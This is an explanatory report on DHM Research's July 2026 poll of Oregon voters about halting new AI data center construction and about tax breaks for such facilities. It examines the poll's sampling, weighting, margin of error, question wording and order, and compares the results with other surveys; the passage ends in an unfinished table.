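# Oregon's 2026 poll on pausing new AI data centers: what it found and how to judge it

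## The poll, the firm that ran it and Oregon's data centers

From July 23 to July 28, 2026, DHM Research, an opinion research firm in Portland, asked 600 registered Oregon voters about artificial intelligence (AI) and about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services. Two results made the news. The poll found that 66% supported a temporary halt to building new AI data centers, 25% opposed it and 9% said they did not know. It also found that 73% opposed tax breaks to attract such facilities, 21% supported them and 6% said they did not know. DHM released the results on August 4, three months before Oregon elected a governor.

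The exact figures are in DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026). The firm asked voters about ten policies, including the halt and the tax breaks. Five were friendly to AI and data centers, and five were restrictive. In its write-up, *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI*, the firm said it asked because nobody knew much about which policies Oregon voters wanted, despite all the money and politics involved.

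### The firm and its clients

DHM Research has been polling since its founding in Portland in 1977 and describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. It runs regular "Pulse" surveys of voters and residents in Oregon, Washington and California, and says in *DHM Pulse Data* that it posts the data for transparency and as a public service. The July poll was one of these surveys. DHM paid for it itself, according to VanderHart's (2026) Oregon Public Broadcasting story, *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*. John Horvick, the firm's senior vice president, told Willamette Week (2026), a Portland newspaper, that DHM wanted to see what feelings "might shape the debate in November."

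Most of the firm's work is for paying clients, and some of them have a stake in this subject. DHM Research lists the business lobby Oregon Business & Industry, the cities of Portland, Salem and Eugene, and Washington County, which has the state's largest suburban cluster of data centers. Oregon Public Broadcasting, which covered the poll, is also a client. DHM Research's *Case Studies* adds the Portland Metro Chamber, the electric utility Seattle City Light and Northwest RiverPartners, for which the firm has tracked opinion on hydropower for nearly 15 years. None of the clients on either page is a data center operator.

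That list shows no obvious tilt. A business lobby would presumably have preferred a result friendlier to data centers, and a city weighing limits on them might have liked the one DHM got, but neither paid for this poll. Like any pollster, DHM gains publicity from a striking number. The published questionnaire omits 19 questions (numbers 10 to 14 and 38 to 51), which DHM marks as withheld without giving a reason.

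The Pulse series also shows that voters were unhappy about more than data centers in July. Only 22% of respondents thought Oregon was headed in the right direction and 60% thought it was on the wrong track, both the worst readings in DHM Research's published series, which goes back to February 2020. The share who rated the state's economy as poor was 76%, up from 54% the previous September.

### Terms used in the firm's documents

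DHM released two documents with its write-up. The toplines list the questions and the whole sample's answers, including the 66% and the 73%. The crosstabs, in DHM Research's *DHM Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026), break down the same answers by party, age, sex, region, income and other characteristics. Each group has a column with a letter. A letter beside a figure means that the figure is higher than the one in that letter's column by more than chance would easily explain.

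Oregonians can register to vote without joining a party. These non-affiliated voters made up 39% of the sample, more than the Democrats (32%) or the Republicans (24%). The crosstabs combine them with members of minor parties in one column.

A registered voter is anyone on the voter roll, while a likely voter is someone the pollster expects to cast a ballot, usually because the person has voted before or promises to vote this time. DHM polled 600 registered voters, contacting them from the roll by phone and text message. This matters because the roll includes people who seldom vote. Of the 600, 43% had voted in all four of the past elections that DHM checked, and 8% had voted in none. A poll of registered voters is a reasonable guide to what the whole electorate thinks, but a less direct guide to how the people who turn out in a given November will vote.

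DHM Research gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4 percentage points for the full sample, meaning that chance in drawing the sample would shift a result by no more than that 95 times in 100. The margin is much wider for small groups within the sample, nearly 10 points for a group of 100. It doesn't include errors from other sources, such as a badly worded question or some kinds of people being reluctant to answer pollsters.

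### What makes a data center an "AI" data center

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, announced a seven-member Data Center Advisory Committee in January 2026, and much of the public information about the state's data center industry comes from people who testified to the committee. One was Jeff Omelchuck, the retired head of the industry association Infrastructure Masons. His *Data Center Overview* (2026) begins by listing what an ordinary site contains: rows of server racks, transformers and switchgear, batteries and diesel generators for power cuts, cooling equipment, and a small amount of office space. Nearly all of the building serves to supply the racks with electricity and remove their heat.

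Omelchuck then sorted data centers by decade. In the 1990s, companies put up buildings for their own computers. In the 2000s, specialist landlords began leasing space to many tenants at once, an arrangement known as colocation. Cloud computing followed in the 2010s, letting customers rent computing from a company such as Amazon or Google instead of owning servers. Hyperscale data centers, which are very large facilities for a single operator, arrived with it. AI data centers appeared in the 2020s.

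AI data centers differ physically from cloud data centers mainly in how much power each rack draws. A cloud rack draws tens of kilowatts, or at most the low hundreds, and fans can usually cool it. By Omelchuck's figures, racks of the graphics chips that train and run AI models were on course to draw 600 kilowatts in 2027. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid to the racks. AI sites are also larger. Omelchuck's example was the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which covers 800 acres and has 1.2 gigawatts of power, while a big cloud site might use a few hundred megawatts.

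By that strict standard, Oregon may have had no AI data centers in February 2026. Omelchuck's slide on the state listed zero, followed by a question mark. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026) said most of the hyperscale centers used for AI are in eastern Oregon, which implies that the state has a fair number. The industry tracker Cleanview doesn't separate AI centers from others because, according to its *Data centers in Oregon*, most new campuses can serve both AI and cloud customers. The advisory committee's September report, as summarized in Jefferson Public Radio's *Nine months in, Kotek's Data Center Advisory Committee shares many questions* (2026), classed most Oregon sites as small and "non-AI-oriented," handling work such as payment processing, streaming and data storage.

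Cleanview's position seems the most sensible one for new construction, and it means the poll's wording is imprecise. DHM asked about "new AI data center construction" without defining it. Respondents could have read the phrase strictly, as a kind of building that Oregon barely has, or loosely, as most of what Amazon, Google or Meta might build there next.

### Oregon's industry: how many, where and whose

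The press usually puts the number of data centers in Oregon at about 125. Published counts range from 111 to 144, and much of the difference depends on whether they include sites that do not exist yet. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers*, which used a commercial directory in February 2026, listed 115 in operation and 27 planned, for a total of 142, the ninth most of any state. *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala and Ferreira, 2026), a preliminary study for the advisory committee by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and a University of Virginia research center, listed 111 operating and 32 to come but gave the total as 144, without explaining the extra one. News reports that Oregon "hosts" as many as 144 therefore include buildings that developers have only proposed or begun. There is also no firm definition of a data center,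 as ECOnorthwest's presenters told legislators in September, so even a careful count of working sites involves some judgment.

Growth has been fast on any count. An official of the state's land-use agency told the committee that Oregon had 8 data center buildings in 2000 and 123 by 2025, according to Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 3* (2026). Most of them stand in a few places, and Omelchuck matched the places to their owners:

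| Place | County and region | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro | Washington County, west of Portland | Colocation companies, among them Digital Realty, STACK, Aligned, QTS, NTT and Flexential |
| Boardman | Morrow County, on the Columbia River in the east | Amazon |
| Hermiston and Umatilla | Umatilla County, next to Morrow | Amazon |
| The Dalles | Wasco County, on the Columbia between Portland and Boardman | Google |
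| Prineville | Crook County, central Oregon | Apple and Meta |

Morrow and Umatilla counties alone had more than 50 data centers running by September 2026 (Sierra, 2026, *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*). The state's largest operating campus by power capacity, one of Amazon's, is in Morrow County.

The company that owns a data center may not be the one that uses its computers. Omelchuck estimates that hyperscale companies lease about 60% of all colocation space, so a building in Hillsboro with a landlord's name on it may well be full of a large cloud company's servers. Landlords sign non-disclosure agreements with those tenants and often buy land through shell companies. Omelchuck, who spent years in the industry, listed this secrecy among the reasons that communities distrust it.

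The number of buildings is also a poor measure of size. Omelchuck classed about 61 of 123 sites, roughly half, as cloud hyperscale, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's later statement that most are small. But Omelchuck and the committee both agree with Wirkkala and Ferreira that a limited class of very big facilities accounts for most of the industry's capacity. Eastern Oregon has 70 of the 111 operating sites and 15.7 million of about 22 million square feet of floor space.

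New building, however, is shifting to western Oregon, which has 23 of the 32 future sites. Those sites would enlarge the industry's floor space there by 80% within five years, compared with 12% growth in the east. Most of the planned western development is in Washington County. Data center companies had built largely out of sight of voters in the Portland area and the Willamette Valley to its south, but were now applying for permits near their homes. This matters for a statewide poll because those two areas supplied 69% of DHM's sample.

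Data centers employ few people once they are running. Wirkkala and Ferreira estimated 2,630 operating jobs statewide, about 0.2% of employment, with 2,205 of them in eastern Oregon. The industry provides around 15% of jobs in Morrow County but less than 0.1% in Washington County. The press has also reported a figure of almost 1% of Oregon jobs, which comes from the same study and also includes jobs in construction, at suppliers, and at the shops and services where all these workers spend their pay.

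Jefferson Public Radio's *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (2026) gave the usual reasons companies build data centers in the state: no sales tax, generous property tax incentives and relatively cheap electricity. The lack of a sales tax matters more to data centers than to most industries because servers are expensive and wear out, and a company in a state that taxes them pays the tax again each time it replaces them. The property tax incentives were worth more than $400 million a year, according to VanderHart. Much of the electricity comes from dams, which also lets companies report low carbon emissions. Omelchuck added plentiful land and eight undersea cables from Asia, three of which run to Hillsboro. Jefferson Public Radio's September article on the advisory committee also listed the state's moderate climate. Data centers also attract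 other data centers, since companies like to keep their computers close to the data and networks they already use.

Omelchuck listed tax breaks among the priorities of colocation firms and cloud companies when they choose a site, but not among those of AI hyperscale developers. Those developers' listed priorities were fast permits for a huge campus and either a huge supply of power or quick permission to generate their own. If Omelchuck is right, a tax break would do less to attract AI hyperscale data centers than it did to attract the data centers Oregon already has.

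### Events before the poll

Opposition had reached the legislature and the ballot box well before DHM began its interviews. In Hillsboro, residents and a city councilor, Kipperlyn Sinclair, were calling by April for a moratorium, a legal act that stops approvals for a set time, as Axios (2026) reported. Three events stand out, all of them in Jefferson Public Radio's account:

- **March 2026:** The Oregon Legislature passed a one-year pause on one property tax break for new data centers.
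- **May 2026:** Tammy Carpenter and Myrna Muñoz, both critics of data centers in Washington County, won Democratic primaries for the legislature.
- **Late July 2026:** Hillsboro's city council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium on new data center approvals.

Muñoz beat a sitting state senator, and politicians tend to notice such defeats. The Hillsboro vote came in the week the poll closed, so most respondents had probably answered before it. They had still been exposed to the argument that led to the vote, which had been going on in the Portland area since the spring.

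## How voters were sampled and how large the error may be

### From the voter list to 600 respondents

DHM contacted some voters on the roll by phone, with a live interviewer, and others by text message, with a link to an online questionnaire. In its method note, DHM calls this a mixed-mode survey, though the note's first line describes it as an online survey. DHM doesn't explain in the note how it chose which voters to contact. Pollsters usually choose them at random, and the margin of error assumes that DHM did.

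Because DHM sampled from a voter list instead of dialing random numbers, it could take each person's party, region and voting record from the list without asking, so faulty memories couldn't distort them. Party records matter more in Oregon than they might elsewhere, because the state has an Independent Party with about 153,000 members, and many voters who belong to no party also call themselves independents.

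The Oregon Secretary of State's *Statistical Summary* for the November 2024 election estimated that 94% of eligible Oregonians were on the voter roll, or 3.06 million people out of 3.26 million. About 12% of all adults, including those who could not legally vote, were missing from it. This is not a flaw in a poll of voters, but DHM Research blurs the difference by calling the people it polled "Oregonians." Missing phone numbers may be a bigger gap. DHM could call or text only the registered voters whose numbers it had, and it does not say how many that was.

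DHM set quotas for age, gender, race, education, area of the state and party so that the sample wouldn't fill up with the people who were easiest to reach. A quota is a target number of interviews for a group. If the target for Democrats is 190, the pollster stops accepting Democrats after the 190th and keeps looking for other voters.

Quotas set how many people from each group are in the sample, but not which people. A pollster who needs more young men without degrees will get the ones who answer the phone or tap the link, and they may follow the news more closely than the ones who don't. In a strict random sample, every voter has a known chance of selection, and the pollster keeps trying to reach the people selected instead of replacing them with others of the same type. The usual formula for the margin of error is designed for that kind of sample. Pollsters commonly apply it to quota samples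 too, but that means assuming, without proof, that it works about as well there.

The targets for race and education are harder to check than the others. Oregon's registration reports count voters by party, age and place, so DHM presumably took these targets from another source, perhaps a census survey or a commercial data firm. It doesn't name the source. Education could matter, since 73% of respondents with a high school education or less supported the halt, compared with 58% of those with a four-year degree or more. If degree holders made up 45% of registered voters instead of the 35% in DHM's sample, support for the halt would be 65% instead of 66%.

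Using two survey modes can affect the results because some people soften their opinions when speaking to an interviewer rather than answering on a screen. The effect on the halt question is probably small, since data centers are not an embarrassing subject, but it may be larger in DHM's comparisons over time. DHM Research's *OR Panel* (2025) describes a July 2025 online survey of 502 Oregon residents, which differed in both method and population. If that survey supplied the July 2025 row in DHM's trend tables, as the date and subject suggest, the change in method may explain some of the fall since then, from 43% to 22%, in the share who think Oregon is headed in the right direction.

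### Comparing the sample with the voter roll

The state publishes enough data to check some of DHM's quotas. The party and area figures below come from the Oregon Secretary of State's *Voter Registration Comparison by County* (2026), dated August 4, a week after the last interviews. The age and turnout figures come from the same office's *May 19, 2026 Primary Election Official Voter Registration & Turnout Statistics* (2026).

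| Group | DHM's sample | Voter roll |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 32% | 31.9% |
| Republicans | 24% | 23.9% |
| Non-affiliated voters | 39% | 37.1% |
| Members of other parties | 5% | 7.1% |
| Aged 65 or over | 28% | 27.7% |
| Clackamas, Multnomah and Washington counties | 42% | 42.4% |
| Voted in the May 2026 primary | 66% | 41.9% |

DHM's sample matches the voter roll by party, except that it has two points too many non-affiliated voters and two points too few members of small parties. The two groups total 44% in both columns, so DHM may have used a single quota for everyone outside the two big parties. The younger age bands don't line up, because the state uses 18 to 34 and 35 to 49 while DHM uses 18 to 29 and 30 to 44. If voters are spread evenly within each of the state's bands, about 42% or 43% of the roll is under 45, compared with 43% of DHM's sample.

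DHM set out to match the voter roll on party, age and area, so this agreement shows only that it carried out its plan. Voting in the May primary is a better test because DHM set no quota for it, and the sample is far off on that measure. Two thirds of the respondents had voted in the primary, compared with about two fifths of the state's active voters.

Primary voters were overrepresented in every group. Among Democrats, 72% of the sample had voted in the primary, compared with 53% on the roll. Among Republicans, it was 77% compared with 61%. The gap was widest among non-affiliated voters and members of small parties, at 55% in the sample and 23% on the roll. Oregon automatically registers many people when they deal with the motor vehicle agency, and lists them as non-affiliated. OPB (2024) reported that this group's turnout fell to 57% in the 2024 general election, from about 65% four years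 earlier. Many of its members evidently have little interest in elections, and people who don't vote probably won't answer a pollster's text message either.

DHM's poll is nominally of registered voters, but its respondents vote much more often than registered voters as a whole. That may help in predicting an election, but it biases the poll as a measure of what all three million registered voters think.

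The sample's mix of primary voters and non-voters does not seem to have affected the halt result much. DHM Research's *Crosstabs DHM Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) put support for the halt at 66% among people who voted in the primary and 68% among those who did not. Weighting each group by its true share of the voter roll moves total support from 66% to 67%, and opposition from 25% to 24%. But this correction assumes that the non-voters who answered DHM think like the non-voters who didn't.

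### Working out the margin of error

The 4-point margin comes from a short formula. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* gave a certain answer, the margin at the 95% level is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The part under the square root measures how much the answer would vary from one random sample to the next. The 1.96 widens the range enough to cover 95 samples in 100. Pollsters usually publish the figure for *p* = 0.5, which gives the largest margin that any answer could have. With 600 people, that is:

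1.96 × √(0.25 / 600) = 0.040, or 4.0 points

The margin is a little smaller for results further from 50%. For the 66% who supported the halt, it is 3.8 points, giving a range of about 62% to 70%. For the 73% who opposed tax breaks, it is 3.6 points, giving a range of about 69% to 77%.

The formula for the margin of error does not include the number of voters in Oregon. A random sample of 600 is about as precise for a state with 3 million voters as for a country with 150 million. The margin does depend on the sample size, but it shrinks more slowly than the sample grows. To halve the margin to 2 points, DHM would have had to interview 2,400 people, four times as many.

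The margin of error on a lead is larger than the margin on either side's share, because a respondent who switches sides lowers one share and raises the other. Supporters of the halt led opponents by 41 points, with a margin of about 7 points, so chance alone could plausibly have moved the lead to anywhere from 34 to 48 points.

### Evidence of weighting

All of this assumes that each respondent counted equally. DHM's tables suggest that they did not, because the subgroup counts don't add up to the 600 people surveyed. The counts by area are 253 for the Portland counties, 160 for the Willamette Valley and 188 for the rest of the state, which total 601. The four age groups total 599.

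In two of the tables, the column for the 8 respondents who described themselves as non-binary shows a count of 0 next to a figure of 6%. Six percent of 8 people is about half a person. DHM prints a dash where nobody gave an answer, so most likely one respondent gave this answer, DHM counted that respondent as about half a person, and the software rounded that down to 0.

Weighting would account for all three oddities. A pollster that ends up with too few young people, for instance, can count each of them as 1.2 people and each older person as a bit less than one. The resulting totals are fractions, and rounding them can produce sums that are off by one. Correct unweighted counts of 600 people in three separate areas could not add up to 601. Weighting is still an inference, because DHM's method note describes quotas but no weights, its write-up mentions neither, and the tables may contain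 a mistake.

Weighting is a legitimate practice that most pollsters use, and many list the characteristics they weight by. For its national poll in the same month, AP-NORC (2026) listed age, gender, census division, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. Without such a list from DHM, nobody outside the firm can tell whether weighting corrected the sample a little or a lot. The close match on party and age might reflect who answered the poll or how DHM weighted the answers afterward.

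Weighting also makes a poll's results less precise, a loss that statisticians measure with the design effect. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance can distort it more. A common approximation for the design effect is 1 plus the variance of the weights, after scaling them to average 1. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision.

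For example, to bring the share of primary voters down from 66% to 42%, DHM would have had to count each of them as about 0.64 of a person and everyone else as about 1.69. The variance of those weights is 0.25, so the design effect is 1.25. The 600 interviews would then be as precise as about 480 unweighted ones, and the general margin of error would rise from 4.0 to 4.5 points.

DHM's real design effect is unknown. Values between about 1.3 and 2 are common in opinion polls, and the quotas may have kept DHM's toward the low end by leaving less for the weights to fix. The effect on the two main results would be modest:

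| Design effect | Effective sample size | General margin | Margin for the 66% | Margin for the 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no weighting) | 600 | ±4.0 | ±3.8 | ±3.6 |
| 1.3 | 462 | ±4.6 | ±4.3 | ±4.1 |
| 1.5 | 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.6 | ±4.4 |
| 2.0 | 300 | ±5.7 | ±5.4 | ±5.0 |

The top row shows the margin that DHM published. If DHM weighted the data, a margin of 5 points would have been more accurate than 4. Even with a design effect of 2, support for the halt would range from about 61% to 71%.

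### What DHM did not publish

Besides the weights, DHM left out the response rate, which is the share of the people it tried to reach who completed the survey. If the rate was 2%, DHM had to approach 30,000 voters to get its 600. A low rate does not make a poll wrong, because the error it causes is roughly the share of people who didn't answer multiplied by the difference in opinion between them and those who did. If the two groups think alike, there is no error. But when nearly everyone declines, the poll's accuracy depends almost entirely on that assumption, and without the response rate, readers can't tell how much DHM's poll depends on it.

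DHM also didn't publish how many people answered by phone and how many online. Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026), by contrast, states that 100% of its interviews were text-to-web. The split, ideally with separate results for each mode, would let readers check whether phone and online respondents answered differently about the halt. A large difference would suggest that one group was unusual or that the interviewer's presence affected answers. The wording of the text invitation would also be useful, because if it mentioned AI or data centers, people with strong feelings about them would have had more reason to tap the link.

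The withheld questions fall in two places, and their position matters because earlier questions can get people thinking about a subject. Questions 10 to 14 came after general questions about the direction of the state, the economy and personal finances, and just before the ones on AI and data centers. If they were about electricity bills, they probably raised support for a halt, while questions about the need for jobs might have lowered it. They could just as well have been about the governor's race and had no effect. DHM could settle this by publishing the wording without the answers.

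Questions 38 to 51 came after the halt question, so they could not have influenced answers to it in the same way, but they raise a concern about selective reporting. These fourteen questions could include a follow-up about trade-offs, such as whether people would still want a halt if it cost their county tax revenue, and the answers could change how one reads the 66%. There is no evidence that DHM asked such a question, and pollsters often hold back questions for a later release or because they concern another subject.

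### Errors outside the margin

The margin of error does not account for voters DHM could not contact, voters who did not respond, or differences between the people who filled a quota and the rest of their group. Statisticians use the term "total survey error" for the combined error from these sources, chance, and flaws in the questions.

Researchers can measure a poll's total error by comparing a poll taken just before an election with the actual vote. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison for 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the published margins implied. Polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Several pollsters can therefore agree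 and all be wrong, because the same people are hard for all of them to reach.

Because the poll asked about a policy rather than an election, DHM did not have to guess who would turn out, which is a large source of error in election polls. But many voters have given little thought to a halt on data centers, whereas most know which candidate they prefer by the end of October. No official count will ever show what the true figure was in July, either. Doubling the margin of error is therefore a sensible rule of thumb. It gives a range of about 58% to 74% for support for the halt, and about 66% to 80% for opposition to tax breaks.

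Only a much larger error would overturn the main result. For true support to be only 50%, DHM's figure would have to be 16 points too high, which is four times its published margin of error and about twice the doubled margin. For the two sides to be tied, DHM would have had to overstate support and understate opposition by more than 20 points each. Even if everyone who said they did not know had turned out to be an opponent, the result would still have been 66% to 34%. Opposition to tax breaks was 23 points above half, so overturning that result would take an even larger error.

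An error large enough to bring total support down to half would most likely come from the registered voters who skipped the May primary, because they make up 58% of the roll but only a third of the sample. If DHM's figure for primary voters is right, true support among those who skipped the primary would have to be about 39%, and DHM measured 68%. It is hard to believe that the non-voters who answered differ by almost 30 points from those who didn't, when voting habits made so little difference to people's answers. A loaded or confusing question could more easily produce an error of that size than a faulty sample could.

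## What the questions said and how the answers were reported

DHM Research's two headline questions were short, and neither was obviously loaded. DHM described ten policies as positions "that elected officials in Oregon may take" and asked voters whether they supported or opposed each. The halt was worded "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction." The tax-break policy was worded "Provide tax breaks to attract AI data centers," followed by "and the construction and tech jobs they bring."

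| Answer | Temporary halt | Tax breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 49% | 6% |
| Somewhat support | 17% | 15% |
| Somewhat oppose | 13% | 18% |
| Strongly oppose | 11% | 55% |
| Don't know | 9% | 6% |

The two opposing figures for the halt add up to 24%, while DHM published a total of 25%, because it rounded each number separately.

Most people who took a side felt strongly about it. About three quarters of those who supported the halt supported it strongly, and strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by more than four to one. A majority of the sample strongly opposed the tax breaks, so there would still be a majority against them even if every "somewhat" answer had been a guess.

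DHM's tax question gave voters probably the best reason to say yes, which was jobs, and 73% still said no. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a national survey conducted in April for the advocacy group Climate Power, found that good local jobs were the most convincing argument for a data center, with 39% ranking them among the top three benefits. But "tax breaks" is an unflattering name for the policy, and a question about "incentives" might have drawn slightly more support. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that Americans are much keener to expand "assistance to the poor" than "welfare."

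### The halt among the ten policies

The table gives the results for all ten policies, with the share who felt strongly in brackets. The last column shows which party voters thought was more likely to take each position, which DHM asked first as a separate question.

| Policy | Support (strongly) | Oppose (strongly) | Don't know | Seen as Democratic / Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrictive** | | | | |
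| Make businesses tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot | 93% (82%) | 3% (1%) | 4% | 50% / 27% |
| Make builders of the most powerful AI models run safety tests and report risks to the state | 89% (73%) | 5% (3%) | 6% | 51% / 26% |
| Make chatbot companies check ages and block minors from some features | 86% (68%) | 8% (4%) | 6% | 40% / 32% |
| Ban AI-generated images in campaign advertising | 83% (74%) | 11% (5%) | 6% | 47% / 22% |
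| Temporarily halt new AI data center construction | 66% (49%) | 25% (11%) | 9% | 58% / 17% |
| **Supportive** | | | | |
| Make public schools teach how AI works and how to use it | 58% (25%) | 34% (18%) | 8% | 39% / 25% |
| Give small businesses grants and training to start using AI | 45% (15%) | 46% (27%) | 9% | 40% / 29% |
| Use more AI in state agencies to cut costs and speed up services | 43% (13%) | 49% (33%) | 8% | 16% / 51% |
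| Keep state AI rules minimal to encourage investment and jobs | 31% (13%) | 62% (42%) | 7% | 13% / 63% |
| Give tax breaks to attract AI data centers and their jobs | 21% (6%) | 73% (55%) | 6% | 18% / 59% |

The halt was the least popular of the five restrictive policies, 17 points behind the next one, and it had more than twice as many opponents as any of the others. That isn't surprising, since telling customers that they are talking to a machine costs a business almost nothing, while a halt stops companies from building. Still, the halt had more support than any of the five policies friendly to AI.

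### What the halt question left open

DHM did not say how long the halt would last. Hillsboro's lasts 120 days, while the one in a bill that several Oregon lawmakers proposed in August would last three years. Respondents could have had either length in mind, or another.

DHM also did not say who would impose the pause. The introduction to the list narrows this to elected officials in Oregon, but that could mean the governor, the legislature, or any county commission or city council. The question does not define "AI data center" or specify a size, whereas the lawmakers' bill would apply only to large facilities.

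"New construction" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include projects that already have local approval. According to KLCC's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026), Amazon already had local approval for ten more data centers in Morrow County by October. Supporters of a halt would presumably disagree about whether to stop those ten, since some would think it unfair to cancel projects that a county had approved.

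DHM's question did not mention jobs or tax revenue that Oregon might lose, or electricity or water, so it left out arguments on both sides. But mentioning a possible downside can change answers a great deal. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When its question added that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support was 43%.

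This vagueness probably raised support for the halt. People tend to fill in missing details for themselves, so any actual bill would disappoint some supporters who had imagined something milder. It would also win over some opponents who had imagined something harsher, but there were more supporters to lose (66%) than opponents to gain (25%). Support for a particular moratorium could easily be lower than 66%, depending on its terms.

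### Whether the order of the questions affected the answers

DHM began the topic by asking respondents for their impressions of AI and data centers. Half the sample rated "artificial intelligence, or AI," and 61% of them had a negative impression. The other half rated AI chatbots, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, and 60% had a negative impression. Everyone then rated data centers, and 71% had a negative impression, including 49% who were very negative.

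Next, DHM Research read the ten policies and asked which party was more likely to favor each. It then went through the same ten again and asked for the respondent's own view. DHM said it wanted to compare how voters see the parties with what the voters themselves prefer. So before respondents gave an opinion on the halt, they had already judged data centers and had heard the halt described once as something a party might want.

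Such questions can sway later answers, an effect called priming. The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, describes a 2014 experiment in which 86% of Americans agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a parent to spank a child, but only 70% agreed if they had first answered a question about a man hitting a woman. Pew Research Center's guide gives several examples from Pew's own polls, with differences of 6 to 15 points.

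If DHM's earlier questions had an effect of that size, adding between 6 and 16 points to support for the halt, the figure without them would be between 50% and 60%. But examples in guides are chosen for their large effects, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

Answers about the policies supportive of AI are some evidence that the opening questions didn't turn people against everything to do with AI. 58% wanted schools to teach AI, and voters split almost evenly on grants for small businesses. This is weaker evidence about data centers in particular, because DHM had also asked for an impression of them, and voters took the side against the industry on both data center policies.

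Asking the party question before asking for people's own views may have somewhat widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans in DHM's results. Respondents who had just called the halt a Democratic position had a new reason to support it if they were Democrats and to oppose it if they were Republicans. These effects would partly cancel out in the total.

DHM also doesn't say whether it shuffled the items in the list, as pollsters often do so that no item always benefits or suffers from its neighbors. In the published questionnaire, tax breaks come first and the halt comes last both times. If DHM used that order, voters reached the halt after supporting four other restrictions by wide margins, and some may have kept saying "support" out of habit. Or the halt may have looked drastic after four milder rules, which would have lowered its support.

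Some people say yes to almost anything a pollster asks, a habit researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* shows that it can distort estimates of how many people hold a political belief. Pew Research Center says the habit is stronger among people with less education and when an interviewer is present, as one was for DHM's phone respondents.

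The tax question limits how much this could have mattered. Anyone who supported every policy automatically would have supported tax breaks, and only 21% did. Even if all of them were automatic supporters, which is surely an exaggeration, removing them would leave 79 of every 100 respondents, of whom 45 supported the halt and 25 opposed it. The halt would still have clear majority support, at 57% to 32%.

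The results by education are a second check on whether voters were simply agreeing with the pollster. Voters with a high school education or less were the strongest supporters of the halt, as acquiescence would predict, but it should also have made them more likely than voters with four-year degrees to support tax breaks and safety tests for AI models. DHM Research's crosstabs show that they were no more likely to support tax breaks (18% versus 19%) and less likely to support safety tests (85% versus 92%).

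### How wording changes opinions of data centers

The words in a question can matter more than the order. Two national surveys from 2026, both sponsored by the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, show how much wording can matter. For the first, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), the polling firm Blue Rose Research collected 5,428 responses online between January 30 and February 3. The survey asked whether respondents would support or oppose an AI data center near their community if it ran mainly on a given source of energy.

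When the power source was clean energy "like wind or solar," 53% were in favor and 28% were against, for a net support (the share in favor minus the share against) of +25 points. When it was fossil fuels "like coal or natural gas," 31% were in favor and 47% were against, for a net of −16. Changing the power source named in the question changed net support by 41 points.

Blue Rose did not include a version of the question that named no energy source, but Global Strategy Group did in the second survey. It polled 1,003 registered voters from April 9 to April 19, plus extra interviews in some groups. Net support for a data center in the respondent's community was −9 when the question didn't mention energy and +31 when it specified clean energy instead of fossil fuels. Location also mattered, since net support for building data centers in the United States generally was +9.

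Climate Power had an interest in these results. In its memo, Global Strategy Group urges officials to push for data centers that run on wind and solar, and much of the memo is advice on how to persuade voters. The questions suited that purpose by offering clean power without a drawback such as a higher price or a longer wait. The memo in Climate Power's press release on the first survey also exaggerates slightly by calling voters "strongly" opposed to data centers that use fossil fuels, although 47% is less than half and the published results don't separate strong opposition from mild.

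The 41-point difference could still be real. A data center with a solar farm is a different project from one with a gas plant, and a voter can reasonably want only one of them. DHM's respondents had to imagine the power supply, and the Climate Power surveys suggest that many would have answered differently if DHM had described it.

The levels of support in those surveys are probably out of date. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 61% of Americans opposed a data center near their home in a survey that ran from June 16 to July 19, up 12 points in four months. The public had become more hostile by the time DHM began its interviews, regardless of how pollsters worded the question.

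A poll that described data centers by their everyday uses found more support for them. In early May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centers power the internet service behind remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, and did not mention AI. In that poll, 49% favored a data center in their community and 40% opposed one, a net of +9. Less than three weeks earlier, Global Strategy Group had measured a net of −9 without such a description.

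Pollsters have also found very different levels of support for stopping construction, depending on the alternative they offered. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a temporary ban. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that 49% supported the ban, 16% opposed it and 27% chose the middle option. Napolitan News Service found a tie when it asked voters to choose between a candidate who would ban new data centers because of the energy and water they use and one who would build them for the jobs and tax revenue.

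The lowest figure comes from the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI policy. Less than a week before DHM's interviews began, the firm asked 2,202 registered voters whether they preferred a moratorium or clear rules. Of those voters, 23% chose a moratorium and 57% chose clear rules.

| Poll in 2026 | What voters could choose | For stopping construction | For the alternative |
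|---|---|---|---|
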